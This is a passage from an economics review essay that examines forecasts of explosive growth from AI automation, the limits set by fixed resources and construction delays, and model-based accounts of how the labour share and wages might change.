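The 2047 date is much less reliable than the fit suggests. A power of 0.55 and 28 remaining years imply growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019, by the formula for the date of a singularity. But Roodman reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which means growth of only 3.7 percent a year. Starting from 3.7 percent moves the singularity to about 2068. World output had already fallen behind the curve, much as population did after the 1990s, and the recent years that fit badly matter most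 for a forecast.

Roodman does not expect infinite output, but takes the projection as a sign that the economy tends towards instability in the long run instead of steady growth. Output might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or might collapse if economic activity destroyed something essential. An earlier abstract of the same paper reports that the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources that the economy can use up, and that an explosion can then turn into an implosion.

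Roodman's strongest argument is that standard models produce steady growth only if the modeller assumes that some input grows at a steady rate. Population is the most natural candidate, but its growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in output per person hardly changed. Economists therefore have no simple theory that guarantees another century of 2 percent growth. This is a good reason to include acceleration among the possible outcomes, but it gives little indication of when acceleration might begin.

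### What ends the approximation

In the models, the limit on growth is a fixed factor that is also a gross complement to everything else. As machines multiply, the share of income going to the fixed factor's owners approaches 100 percent and output stops rising, unless better technology raises how much can be produced with the same amount of that factor.

The height of this ceiling depends on the fixed factor's share of income today and on its elasticity of substitution with other inputs. If the elasticity, σ, is constant, output can rise at most by a factor of

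(1 / share)^(σ/(1 − σ))

Growth stops accelerating well before that. According to Trammell and Korinek, when machines do all production and research, growth accelerates as long as the resource share is below λ/β, the ratio that measures how strongly research effort improves technology. The economy-wide estimate of this ratio is one-third, so growth would stop accelerating when resource owners receive a third of all income.

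The following table applies both conditions to a resource that now accounts for 5 percent of income, holding constant its quantity and the technology for using it.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when acceleration ends | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 times today's | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 6.7 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | about 300 times | 8,000 times |

On the hyperbola that starts at 5 percent growth, growth reaches about 11 percent when output is 2.3 times its initial level and about 33 percent when output is 6.7 times that level. The actual rates would be somewhat lower, because the resource slows growth before it ends the acceleration. Even so, with an elasticity of one half, an economy could come close to explosive growth before the acceleration ended.

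Trammell and Korinek doubt that a hard limit will constrain growth soon, because the resource share is low and not noticeably rising, and people use so little of the available sunlight. Rare-earth metals, which electronics depend on, occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so they should not hold growth back permanently as long as there is energy to mine and refine them.

The energy argument is stronger than the one from income shares. As the table shows, if the resource share is 5 percent, the ceiling on output could be less than four times today's level or thousands of times higher. Trammell and Korinek note in a footnote that studies often put the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs far below one over short periods, and higher over long ones. They infer that the resource share has stayed low only because technology has kept making resources go further.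 The distance to the limit therefore depends on whether such progress keeps up with growth.

### Limits that could bind sooner

The short-run elasticity matters more when growth is fast. An economy that doubles in 35 years has time to redesign its factories around a scarce material, but one that doubles in two and a half years must rely mostly on existing equipment. A resource that is plentiful in the long run could therefore still interrupt an acceleration.

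Growiec and Prettner list several constraints that could slow progress in AI, including energy supply, the quality of the electricity grid, cooling and the limits to making chips smaller. They assume that investment can overcome enough of these problems to keep them from holding back growth. On that assumption, output growth could rise towards the pace at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year. They call the possibilities on both sides highly speculative, and their growth figure is not evidence that the constraints are weak.

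Rinehart, a policy analyst, thinks the constraints are strong. Explosive growth would, in Rinehart's view, require data centres to get permits instantly and businesses and consumers to adapt immediately. Past technologies spread slowly. Farm tractors took 20 years to get from the American Wheat Belt to wide use in the Corn Belt, and automatic exchanges took nearly a century to replace hand-operated telephone switchboards. Rinehart also doubts that growth models remain reliable so far outside the experience economists built them to explain.

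To see where delays of this kind would matter, suppose that a power station takes five years to permit and build, and that output follows the hyperbola in the first table. If the station is begun 20 years before the singularity, the economy will be a third larger by the time it opens. If it is begun ten years before, the economy will have doubled, and if six years before, it will have grown sixfold. Unless builders plan far ahead of demand or machines shorten construction, the acceleration probably stops before growth reaches 20 percent a year. If permitting and construction take only two years, the same reasoning puts the limit at 50 percent.

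Rinehart's objection is therefore convincing against the final stage of a singularity but weaker against its early stages. Permits and construction could keep growth below 30 percent and still allow 10 or 15 percent, several times what any leading economy has sustained. Rinehart accepts that AI could be revolutionary without explosive growth, and says that even a doubling of productivity would be groundbreaking. So the disagreement is mostly about how high the growth rate would rise before it levelled off.

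### A criterion that allows for limits

A definition can avoid infinity by requiring the growth rate to rise over a stated period and pass a stated level. For example, it could require average output growth to increase in three consecutive five-year periods and exceed 10 percent a year in the last. Output should count only when it is above its previous peak, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's test, so that a recovery from a slump does not qualify.

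On the hyperbola that starts 20 years before the singularity, growth averages 5.9 percent in the first five years, 8.4 percent in the next five and 14.9 percent in the five after that. The economy meets the criterion with five years left, when output has risen fourfold, and any limit it reaches later does not change that. The criterion also works for a Type I explosion. In the earlier example where growth starts at 7 percent and technology improves by 2 percent a year, the five-year average first exceeds 10 percent between years 15 and 20.

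If the acceleration stops sooner and growth then stays at 8 or 10 percent, the economy may fail this test but pass one for a growth jump. A definition that accepts either kind of break needs both tests.

Ordinary S-curves do not meet the criterion by accident. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the growth rate is

r × (1 − output / ceiling)

where r is the rate at which output would grow if there were no ceiling. If r is 10 percent, growth is 9 percent when output is a tenth of the ceiling, 5 percent at half and 1 percent at nine-tenths. The yearly increase in output keeps getting larger until the halfway point, so the curve bends upwards on a graph and looks like acceleration. But the growth rate falls from the start, so the curve fails the requirement of a rising rate.

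An S-curve on top of ordinary growth is harder to exclude. If most of the 78 percent gain from automating cognitive work arrives along an S-curve over ten years, growth rises from 2 percent to an average of about 8 percent in the best five years, then falls back. The 10 percent threshold excludes this case, but a 6 percent threshold would rely entirely on the number of consecutive rises to exclude it.

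Random variation is another reason to require both parts. If five-year averages fluctuated randomly around a constant rate, four in a row would be in ascending order one time in 24. Even a long rise is not enough. The growth rate of world population rose for centuries, with interruptions, but never went far above 2 percent a year.

### Short records of growth

Critics can correctly object that a few decades of data cannot distinguish hyperbolic from exponential growth. On the hyperbola that begins at 5 percent, the growth rate rises by only about a third of a percentage point a year at first. After five years, output is less than 5 percent higher than it would have been with constant 5 percent growth, and a single recession could hide the difference.

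The population forecast illustrates the problem over a longer period. On von Foerster's curve, population doubles between 1960 and 1993. It also doubles if it grows at a constant 2.1 percent a year, and the two paths never differ by more than about 6 percent in between, which is less than the curve's typical error in fitting past population. But by 1993 the curve's growth rate has reached 3 percent, far above the constant 2.1 percent.

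Even two thousand years of data leave the date of a singularity uncertain. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a curve with a singularity around 2100 fits the population estimates reasonably well if one also changes the exponent. Other equations can produce a similar history without a singularity. Roodman notes that growth in Lee's model can accelerate forever while output stays finite at every date. Hanson's account adds up several exponential processes, each faster than the last.

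The objection rules out a definition that requires growth to be hyperbolic, but it is weaker against a criterion based on the growth rate. An economy whose growth has risen for 15 years and now exceeds 10 percent has broken with the past, whichever equation describes it best. Statisticians should compare growth rates directly rather than ask whether output is still close to a fitted curve. For example, Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was accurate for the level of population, but the growth rate had peaked about twenty years earlier.

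## A labour share that falls toward zero

An economy could pass any of the growth tests whether workers receive most of its income or almost none. A labour-share test distinguishes these outcomes. In many models of full automation, the share approaches zero and eventually stays below any given positive level, but it remains above zero as long as anyone earns a wage. A usable test therefore needs a specific threshold above zero and a date.

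### Perfect substitutes

With perfect substitutes, output is AK + BL, and under competition machines and workers each earn what they contribute, so

labour share = BL / (AK + BL)

Suppose workers contribute 60 and machines 40 to an initial output of 100. The number of workers stays constant, and their contribution grows by 2 percent a year while that of machines grows by 10 percent.

| Years after the start | Workers' contribution | Machines' contribution | Labour share |
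|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |
| 10 | 73 | 104 | 41 percent |
| 30 | 109 | 698 | 13 percent |
| 50 | 161 | 4,696 | 3 percent |

The wage rises by 2 percent a year throughout, because what a worker adds to the sum doesn't depend on the number of machines.

The ratio of labour income to machine income falls by about 7 percent a year. The labour share at first falls by nearly 2 percentage points a year, and once it is small it halves about every nine years. It drops below 30 percent in year 17, below 10 percent in year 35 and below 1 percent in year 67. The choice of threshold can therefore change the date at which AI counts as transformative by 50 years, even though the technology does not change in that time.

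### How the elasticity sets the direction and the speed

When machines and workers are imperfect substitutes, the production function with constant elasticity gives a simple rule:

capital income / labour income = (AK / BL)^ρ

As machines become more plentiful relative to workers, the labour share falls if the two are gross substitutes (ρ > 0) and rises if they are gross complements (ρ < 0).

The next table uses the same growth rates as the example, 10 percent for effective capital and 2 percent for effective labour, and varies only the elasticity.

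| Elasticity of substitution | Labour share after 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76 percent | 94 percent | 98 percent |
| 0.9 | 62 percent | 66 percent | 70 percent |
| 1 | 60 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| 1.1 | 58 percent | 55 percent | 52 percent |
| 1.6 | 53 percent | 39 percent | 27 percent |
| Infinite | 41 percent | 13 percent | 3 percent |

The upper rows overstate labour's share when workers and machines are complements, because an economy held back by a shortage of workers could not keep adding machines at 10 percent a year. The lower rows show that the long-run limit is a poor guide to the next few decades. With an elasticity of 1.1, the labour share is falling toward zero, but workers still receive half of all income after 50 years.

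### What the estimates say

The survey by Gechert and colleagues finds an average elasticity below one, and a 2019 study by Knoblach and colleagues puts the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, relies on that range and assumes an elasticity of about 0.6.

Karabarbounis calls the elasticity one of the most controversial parameters in economics and gives two reasons for preferring a higher figure. Many low estimates come from regressions on wages that omit other variables correlated with wages. Studies of single firms also miss substitution between firms. If one firm uses only workers and another uses only machines, neither can replace one input with the other. But when machines improve, the second firm's costs fall and it takes customers from the first. The labour share then falls just as it would if the elasticity were above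 one.

Karabarbounis is defending an earlier position here, since he and Brent Neiman estimated an elasticity above one in 2014. They used differences between countries, and Gechert and colleagues list that method among the reasons why published figures are too high.

Differences between kinds of capital may matter more than the average over all capital. *Is software eating the world?* puts the elasticity of substitution with labour at 0.6 for equipment and 1.6 for software, and attributes two-thirds of the fall in Korea's labour share between 1990 and 2018 to software. Half of that effect comes from replacing workers and half from rising markups. Jerbashian, in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, similarly finds that information technology and intellectual property together are gross substitutes for labour in a panel of European countries, while traditional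 capital is a complement. The overall elasticity in the panel is below one but has been rising.

These two results fit the low averages, because most capital is still buildings and ordinary equipment. They also suggest that the average is a poor guide to AI, which is more like software than like those kinds of capital. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes the related point that the economy-wide figure does not necessarily show how easily AI replaces labour within a firm or industry. But an elasticity of 1.6 for today's software is still far from perfect substitution.

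### Robots that make robots

A low elasticity of substitution between equipment and work does not protect the labour share if robots can do the work. *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) models industries that combine equipment with tasks that either people or robots can do. In the model, what happens to the labour share depends on whether robots can build more robots without human help.

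In their example, making robots takes equipment and work, with an elasticity of substitution of one half between them. One unit of work yields at most two units of robot services, however plentiful equipment becomes. If a robot does more than half as much work as a person, its work can produce more robot services than it uses up. Robot-making then doesn't need people, and the price of robots has a ceiling. As long as some households save patiently, the economy keeps growing and the labour share falls to zero. If a robot does half as much work as a person or less, robot-making always needs people, automation is never profitable, and the labour share stays at 50 percent.

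This model has no technological progress. Capital accumulates while the number of people stays fixed, so wages rise relative to the price of robots until firms switch to them.

### Essential tasks that stay with people

The labour share can stay well above zero if some essential tasks always need people. In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, machines do a fraction m of tasks and workers do the rest. With an elasticity of one half between tasks,

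capital income / labour income = (m / (1 − m))² / (K / L)

Automation raises m and moves income towards capital, while accumulation raises capital per worker, K/L, which makes automated goods cheaper and moves income back towards labour. If machines go from doing half of all tasks to doing three-quarters, the first term rises from 1 to 9. Capital per worker then has to grow ninefold to keep the labour share unchanged, which takes 111 years at 2 percent a year.

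If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, capital's share in the simplest version of the model settles at

(growth + depreciation) / investment rate

In this example, the economy invests 25 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year and, if fully automated, would produce annual output equal in value to its capital stock. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, growth is about 2 percent, capital gets 28 percent of income and workers get 72 percent. If machines take over 5 percent, growth is about 10 percent and workers get 40 percent of income. At 10 percent, growth reaches 20 percent and the labour share goes to zero in the limit, even though people still have some tasks at every date. Aghion and colleagues credit Pascual Restrepo with working out that automation this fast eliminates the labour share.

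The labour share therefore stays positive in this model across a wide range of automation speeds. It stays exactly constant only if automation slows down at just the right rate as capital accumulates, which Aghion and colleagues call "very much a knife-edge condition". In their simulation of that case, the labour share stays flat for 150 years while growth keeps accelerating, so a test based only on the labour share would not detect the acceleration.

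For the labour share to stay above zero, the tasks left to humans must also be essential. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth stalls, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. If computers can eventually do all the bottleneck work, the labour share goes to zero even if some supplementary work remains exclusively human. Ray and Mookherjee reach a similar conclusion about goods that by their nature need a human, such as live music. The labour share cannot stay above the share of spending that goes to such goods. If buyers are sensitive to price, that share of spending shrinks to zero as these goods become ever more expensive relative to everything else.

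Consumer tastes could keep the labour share from falling to zero if people, as they grew richer, kept moving their spending towards goods that machines could not yet make. In an example by Ray and Mookherjee, people spread their spending evenly over n goods, n grows with income, and machines fully take over only about the first √n of them. With 100 goods, machines have taken over about 10, and with 10,000 goods about 100, so automated goods become a negligible share of spending. Some evidence suggests that higher incomes do move spending towards labour-intensive goods. But this protects the labour share only if new goods always keep appearing faster than machines take them over, and if buyers accept the rising prices of goods that need human labour.

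A fall in the labour share can also reverse. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider an economy where AI takes over some essential tasks completely but can never do others. The share of income going to AI first rises, perhaps for a long time, and then shrinks back towards zero as the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. People end up with the same share as if AI had remained a tool. A test based on the labour share should therefore require a low share to persist.

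### Machines that build machines, and services that need people

Trammell and Korinek take their exception to the falling labour share, in which machines build machines but consumer goods still need people, from Mookherjee and Ray. Consumption comes from the part of capital K that does not build machines, combined with a fixed number of workers L:

C = ((1 − s)K)^a × L^(1−a)

Here s is the fraction of capital that builds machines. If capital grows by 10 percent a year and a is 0.4, consumption grows by 4 percent a year and workers always receive 60 percent of consumption spending. Their share of total output, which includes the new machines, is lower but also constant, at about 51 percent when s is 0.3.

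Any elasticity above one in consumer services sends the labour share to zero in the long run, and any elasticity below one makes consumption growth depend on improvements in what workers can do. Trammell and Korinek therefore set aside the case of an elasticity of exactly one. That case is more robust for a test with a deadline, because elasticities between 0.9 and 1.1 keep the share between about 52 and 70 percent for half a century (see the elasticity table).

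### Automated research with human production

If machines take over only research, workers remain the bottleneck in production and the labour share stays positive, though it may drop once. When growth speeds up, capital falls relative to output unless people invest more, and if capital and labour are complements, scarcer capital earns a larger share of income. The task model's formula for capital's share also applies here. On the same assumptions, a rise in growth from 2 to 6 percent would cut the labour share from 72 to 56 percent, where it would stay.

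No parameter has to take an exact value in this case, but the arrangement may not last. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. Research on that scale would probably also speed up the invention of machines that can produce goods without people, and the labour share would then no longer be protected from falling.

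### New tasks for people

Technological change has always created new tasks as well as automating old ones. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models an economy in which firms can pay for research that does either, and people start with an advantage in the new tasks. If capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines take over every task. Otherwise the economy has a stable path on which new tasks appear as fast as old ones are automated, and the labour share stays constant. The path is stable because a burst of automation makes labour cheaper, which reduces the reward for automating more and raises the reward for creating new tasks.

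That stability makes this the least knife-edge of the constant-share cases, provided people get the new tasks first. Ray and Mookherjee ask why new tasks couldn't favour robots from the start. When they allow equal opportunities for improving people, robots and equipment, the labour share again goes to zero, because plentiful capital makes improvements to capital at least as valuable as improvements to people.

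Trammell and Korinek add that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that matched all of them could do any new task as soon as it appeared. They also see many modern office jobs as specialised versions of the scribe's or philosopher's job in earlier societies, so new job titles may make the work seem newer than it was. Past machines replaced particular skills, and the new-task argument is strong for such technology, but it is weak for technology that replaces the ability to learn skills.

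### Robots that rising wages make worth building

The labour share could start to fall without any sudden advance in technology. In Trammell and Korinek's model of costly robots, with the same one-third exponent as before, firms start building robots once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. If a robot costs $2 million and capital per worker starts at $300,000 and grows by 2 percent a year, firms start building robots after about 61 years. If the price also falls by 5 percent a year, they start after about 17.

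From then on, the model implies that

labour share = 1 / (1 + capital per worker / price of a robot)

The labour share is still two-thirds when the first robot appears. It falls to one-half when capital per worker has doubled, and to 20 percent when capital per worker has grown eightfold. If the price of robots stays constant and capital per worker grows by 5 percent a year, the share reaches those levels after 14 and 43 years. At 2 percent growth, it takes 35 and 105 years, and the share falls by less than 5 percentage points in the first decade.

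Trammell and Korinek conclude that the labour share is likely to collapse at some point, whether or not current data show any sign of it. Their argument assumes that robots that can do all work can be built at some price, and that this price does not rise with wages. The second assumption is the same as Ray and Mookherjee's condition that robots can make robots. If people remain essential to making robots, the price rises with wages and robots may never be worth building.

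The need to finance automation could also slow the labour share's fall. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings fund part of the investment in automation. If automation cuts workers' incomes too early, it reduces the savings available for further investment. This problem disappears once the owners of machines save enough to pay for further automation themselves.

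### Explanations of past declines

Labour shares have already fallen in most large economies. Karabarbounis groups the proposed explanations into technology, capital markets, product markets, labour markets and globalisation. He favours technology but says there is no strong consensus.

The case for technology and cheaper capital as causes rests on how widespread the decline is, since countries as different as India and the United States are unlikely to have had unrelated falls at the same time. Between 2001 and 2021, the quality-adjusted price of computers and electronics in the United States fell by 52 percent, while that of educational services rose by 75 percent. But cheaper capital lowers the labour share only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, which is disputed. *Capital Composition and the Decline of the Labor Share*, a summary of research by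 Kerspien, Madsen and Strulik on 16 countries over two centuries, offers an explanation that avoids this dispute. Machinery replaces workers while buildings complement them, so a shift towards machinery can lower the labour share whatever happens to the total amount of capital.

Market power is the main rival explanation for the decline in the labour share, but estimates of how much markups (prices relative to costs) have risen vary widely. Karabarbounis and Neiman found that markups rose by about 6 percentage points worldwide over four decades, enough to explain about half of the decline. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger found that US markups rose from about 20 percent of cost to about 60 percent, a figure that Karabarbounis considers too large to make economic sense.

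The evidence that weaker bargaining power lowered the labour share is mixed. Germany's labour share fell faster after reforms in the 2000s weakened workers' position, but shares also fell in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where collective bargaining remained strong. Trade with rich countries should have raised the labour share in poorer countries, but it mostly fell there too. Globalisation may still have lowered labour shares in other ways, such as by making imported equipment cheaper.

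Commentators on the latest US figures repeat this disagreement. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a falling labour share "the surefire marker" of the adoption of AI agents. Long, of Navy Federal, told S&P Global (2026) that spending on AI was shifting returns from workers to shareholders. The blogger econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, points instead to bargaining power, the political power of capital, the tax code and financial markets. Any of these causes could lower the share by a few points, so a fall of that size cannot settle the disagreement. Firms could also be using AI agents while the share is steady or rising, since agents that complement workers would raise it.

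### Choosing a threshold

A threshold should be out of reach for these other causes. Karabarbounis's figures show how fast the share has moved before:

| Record | Fall in the labour share, points per decade |
|---|---|
| United States, 1971 to 1995, median of six measures | 1.1 |
| United States, 1996 to 2022, median of six measures | 2.2 |
| United States, fastest on any measure in any period since 1929 | 3.9 |
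| Median of 16 countries, 1970 to 2019 | 1.8 |
| US wholesale trade, among the fastest-falling industries, since the late 1980s | 8 to 9 |

A fall of 15 points within ten years would be nearly four times as fast as the steepest US trend and much faster than the fall in wholesale trade, a single industry. It would also be hard to attribute to market power. With an elasticity of one, the labour share is inversely proportional to the ratio of price to cost. The disputed rise in markups from 20 to 60 percent would then lower a labour share of 60 percent to 45 percent, which is also a 15-point fall, but over about 40 years.

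A test based only on speed would miss a slow collapse, and in the costly-robot model the collapse can take a century. A second test can cover this case by requiring the labour share to fall below 30 percent, about half its present level in rich countries, however long that takes. For market power to halve the share, firms would have to raise their prices from 1.2 times cost to 2.4 times cost.

Either fall should last at least five years and be measured the same way throughout, since the treatment of the self-employed alone can change the labour share by several percentage points. A five-year minimum would exclude a recession or a war boom, but not the long dip and recovery that Growiec and colleagues describe. In the example with perfect substitutes, the economy passes the speed test in its ninth year and the level test in its seventeenth, not counting the five years of confirmation. With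 an elasticity of 1.6, it never passes the speed test and takes 44 years to pass the level test.

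## Wages: why they need a separate test

An economy can pass every growth and labour-share test whether wages are rising, flat or falling. The average wage equals the labour share times output per worker, and full automation drives the labour share towards zero and output per worker up without limit. Suppose the labour share falls from 60 to 6 percent over 30 years. The average wage then rises by about three-quarters if output per worker grows by 10 percent a year, barely changes at 8 percent, and falls by more than half at 5 percent.

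### Imperfect and perfect substitutes

Wages rise quickly if machines are gross but imperfect substitutes for workers. With a fixed number of workers, the production function with constant elasticity gives

wage growth = (1/σ) × output growth + (1 − 1/σ) × growth in what each worker can do

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose output grows by 20 percent a year and technology improves only machines. Wages grow by 10 percent a year if the elasticity is 2, by 4 percent if it is 5 and by 2 percent if it is 10. The labour share heads for zero in all three cases.

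Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have different skills from existing workers, both groups gain from trade, and the total pay of existing workers must rise, although workers in some occupations lose. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills, wages return to their old level once investment has equipped the larger workforce.

If machines and workers have identical skills, they are perfect substitutes. The first term in the formula is then zero, and wages grow only as fast as technology raises what a person can do. That growth may be very slow, because plentiful machines make it more profitable to improve machines than to improve workers.

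### Robots that compete with workers for capital

Better machines can also lower wages by drawing capital away from the equipment that people use. In an example from Trammell and Korinek, one sector produces goods with robots alone and another with workers and equipment. When robots improve, investors move capital into robots until the remaining equipment earns the same return. Each worker is left with less equipment, and the wage is proportional to

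B × A^(−α/(1 − α))

Here B is what each worker can do, A is the output of a unit of capital used as robots, and α is the exponent on equipment. If α is one-third, doubling A cuts equipment per worker by about 65 percent and wages by 29 percent. Wages rise only if B grows more than half as fast as A. If B grows by 2 percent a year and A by 10 percent, wages fall by about 3 percent a year and halve in 23 years.

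Wages behave similarly in the model where robots are costly and firms start building them once capital per worker is high enough. After that point, extra capital doesn't raise wages. Wage growth equals the growth of general technology minus one-third of the rate at which robots become cheaper. If wages grew by 2 percent a year before the first robot, they grow by 1.3 percent a year afterwards if the robot price stays constant, and shrink by about 0.4 percent a year if it falls by 5 percent a year.

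### Land and other fixed factors

A fixed factor such as land worsens the outlook for wages. As the number of robots on the same land grows, each additional robot adds less to output, and so does a person who does the same work.

In Trammell and Korinek's model, land always receives 5 percent of income, and people's willingness to save keeps the return on capital steady in the long run. If technology improves machines and workers equally, a worker who is interchangeable with a robot also has a steady wage. If technology improves only machines, each new machine does the work of more people than the last but earns the same return, so wages fall as fast as machines improve. If machines alone improve by 1 percent a year, output grows by 19 percent a year in the long run and wages fall by 1 percent a year.

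Imperfect substitution can prevent this fall in wages. The condition for rising wages is equivalent to an elasticity of substitution below 1 divided by land's share of income. That threshold is 20 if land's share is 5 percent and 10 if it is 10 percent. In the example with 19 percent growth, an elasticity of 2 would let wages rise by about 9 percent a year.

Wages also depend on which kind of technology improves. In the earlier, longer version of their review, Trammell and Korinek show that wages stay flat if technology improves equipment but not robots. They also describe a model by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which nothing can replace land. There, landowners eventually receive nearly all income, and wages fall towards zero without a lasting rise in growth.

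### Korinek and Suh's simulations

These results describe the long run. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate how wages change before then. Production in their model requires many small tasks, which are gross complements. Tasks are more complex if a machine needs more computing to perform them, and machines become able to do steadily more complex tasks. On every task that machines can do, a unit of capital and a worker are interchangeable.

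Automation affects wages in two ways. It lets plentiful capital do more of the work, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds displaced workers into those tasks. The first effect dominates early and the second late. Workers earn more than a unit of capital only while

capital per worker > automated tasks / tasks that still need people

With ten units of capital per worker, this stops being true once machines can do 91 percent of tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with a very low elasticity of 0.2 between tasks, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent. The whole fall happens before machines can do the last 9 percent of tasks.

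The main simulations use an elasticity of 0.5 and four assumptions about the distribution of tasks. The periods of 5 and 20 years come from a 2023 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Result for wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Complexity has no upper limit, and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year | Rise by about 2 percent a year, roughly in line with output |
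| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start rising again around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year, but the scenarios' parameters imply that wages stay at about 36 percent of their starting level. Wages recover in the fourth scenario because capital catches up with automation and makes workers scarce again.

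If complexity has no upper limit, the result depends on the speed of automation. Korinek and Suh's formulas give these long-run values:

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Output growth | Wage growth | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 2 percent | 57 percent |
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent | 29 percent |
| 14 percent | 18 percent | 8 percent | Falls to zero |
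| 20 percent | 18 percent | None, after a collapse | Falls to zero |

Wages grow fastest, at 18 percent a year, when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. The labour share can therefore fall to zero whether wages double every nine years or fall and never recover.

Two extensions change the wage results in opposite directions. When a fixed factor receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour loses its scarcity after 25, because the fixed factor slows capital accumulation. Automated research can reverse a wage collapse if the feedback between research and production is strong enough to cause a finite-time singularity. Wages then grow explosively along with output, although the labour share still declines. Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors to limit this growth eventually, but they do not model the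 two extensions together.

The recovery also depends on the kind of discoveries the research produces. In their equations, technology multiplies the output of every task, whether a person or a machine performs it. If discoveries improved only machines, wages would stay flat for workers whom machines could fully replace.

How far wages would collapse is also uncertain, because production functions that fit today's data equally well can imply any wage after full automation, including one above today's. The simulations are better evidence that wages can rise for years before a collapse than of how far they would fall.

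### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo is more optimistic about the level of wages. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit. Employers will then pay a worker no more than the cost of the computing that could do the same job. If that computing rents for $80,000 a year, the wage cannot stay above $80,000. Workers in automated jobs earn exactly what the computing costs, while workers earn less than that in jobs that the economy can grow without and that firms leave to people.

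This ceiling stays above zero even as computing becomes abundant. Once computers can do all the essential work, each additional unit of computing adds the same amount of output, so its rental price becomes constant. Wages level off too, and nearly all further growth goes to the owners of computing. If computers also do research, however, better technology raises the value of both computing and labour. If computing grows by 30 percent a year and β, which measures how much harder ideas become to find, is 3, Restrepo's equations imply that output grows by 40 percent a year and wages by 10 percent.

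Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot fall below their pre-AGI level. If they did, a representative group of workers could leave the AGI economy, work as people did before AGI, and produce more than they had been adding to the AGI economy. Total output would then rise, which is impossible if competitive markets already arrange production efficiently.

The argument depends on computing and human skill being the only scarce inputs, as Restrepo acknowledges. Workers who left the AGI economy would also need land and equipment, and would have to outbid that economy for them. Wages can then fall, as in Trammell and Korinek's example of robots that draw capital away from workers.

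In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gains to workers much less certain. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the tasks that required the most expertise. They also question whether workers would still receive their marginal product if great wealth gave the owners of AI companies overwhelming political power.

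In Restrepo's model, the transition could be smooth or abrupt. If computing is the bottleneck, total wages rise continuously, though pay for particular skills falls temporarily. If algorithms are the bottleneck, pay for a skill drops suddenly when machines can do the last task that requires it, because the skill is no longer scarce.

### The estimates for twelve countries

Autor and Kausik study a much smaller change, a modest fall in the labour share from its present level. Automation reduces workers' share of output but can raise output enough that wages still rise. They prove that, under competition and constant returns to scale, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work.

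To find out which side of that maximum countries are on, they fitted a production function with constant elasticity to data on output, capital, hours and productivity. They used US data from 1954 to 2019 and pooled data starting in 1995 for the other eleven countries, ten in Europe plus Japan. The estimated elasticities are 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the rest. In all twelve countries, a lower labour share would raise the average wage, least in Italy and most in Denmark. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the share, such as from 60 to 59.4 percent, would raise the average wage by 2.4 percent.

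The method depends on an assumption about how much work capital replaces. With an elasticity of one, their wage formula reduces to

wage = productivity × labour share × k^(1 − labour share)

where k is capital per hour of work. Suppose k is $200. The fall from 60 to 59.4 percent then raises the wage by about 2 percent. But the formula treats one unit of capital as equivalent to one hour of work at a newly automated task. If the unit is $1,000 instead of $1, k is 0.2, and the same fall in the share lowers the wage by about 2 percent. Autor and Kausik estimate the elasticity from the data but leave this equivalence to the choice of units.

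The model also explains only about 23 percent of the variation in the data it fits for the United States and 15 percent for the other countries. Autor and Kausik restrict their conclusion to competitive economies and average wages, and accept that pay could fall in some sectors. The paper is good evidence that a falling labour share need not hurt workers, but weak evidence that more automation would help them in these twelve countries. It does not address a collapse of the share towards zero.

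### British wages in the Industrial Revolution

The best-known case of wages lagging behind output is Britain in the early nineteenth century. The economic historian Robert Allen named it "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. According to Allen's figures, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019), output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent.

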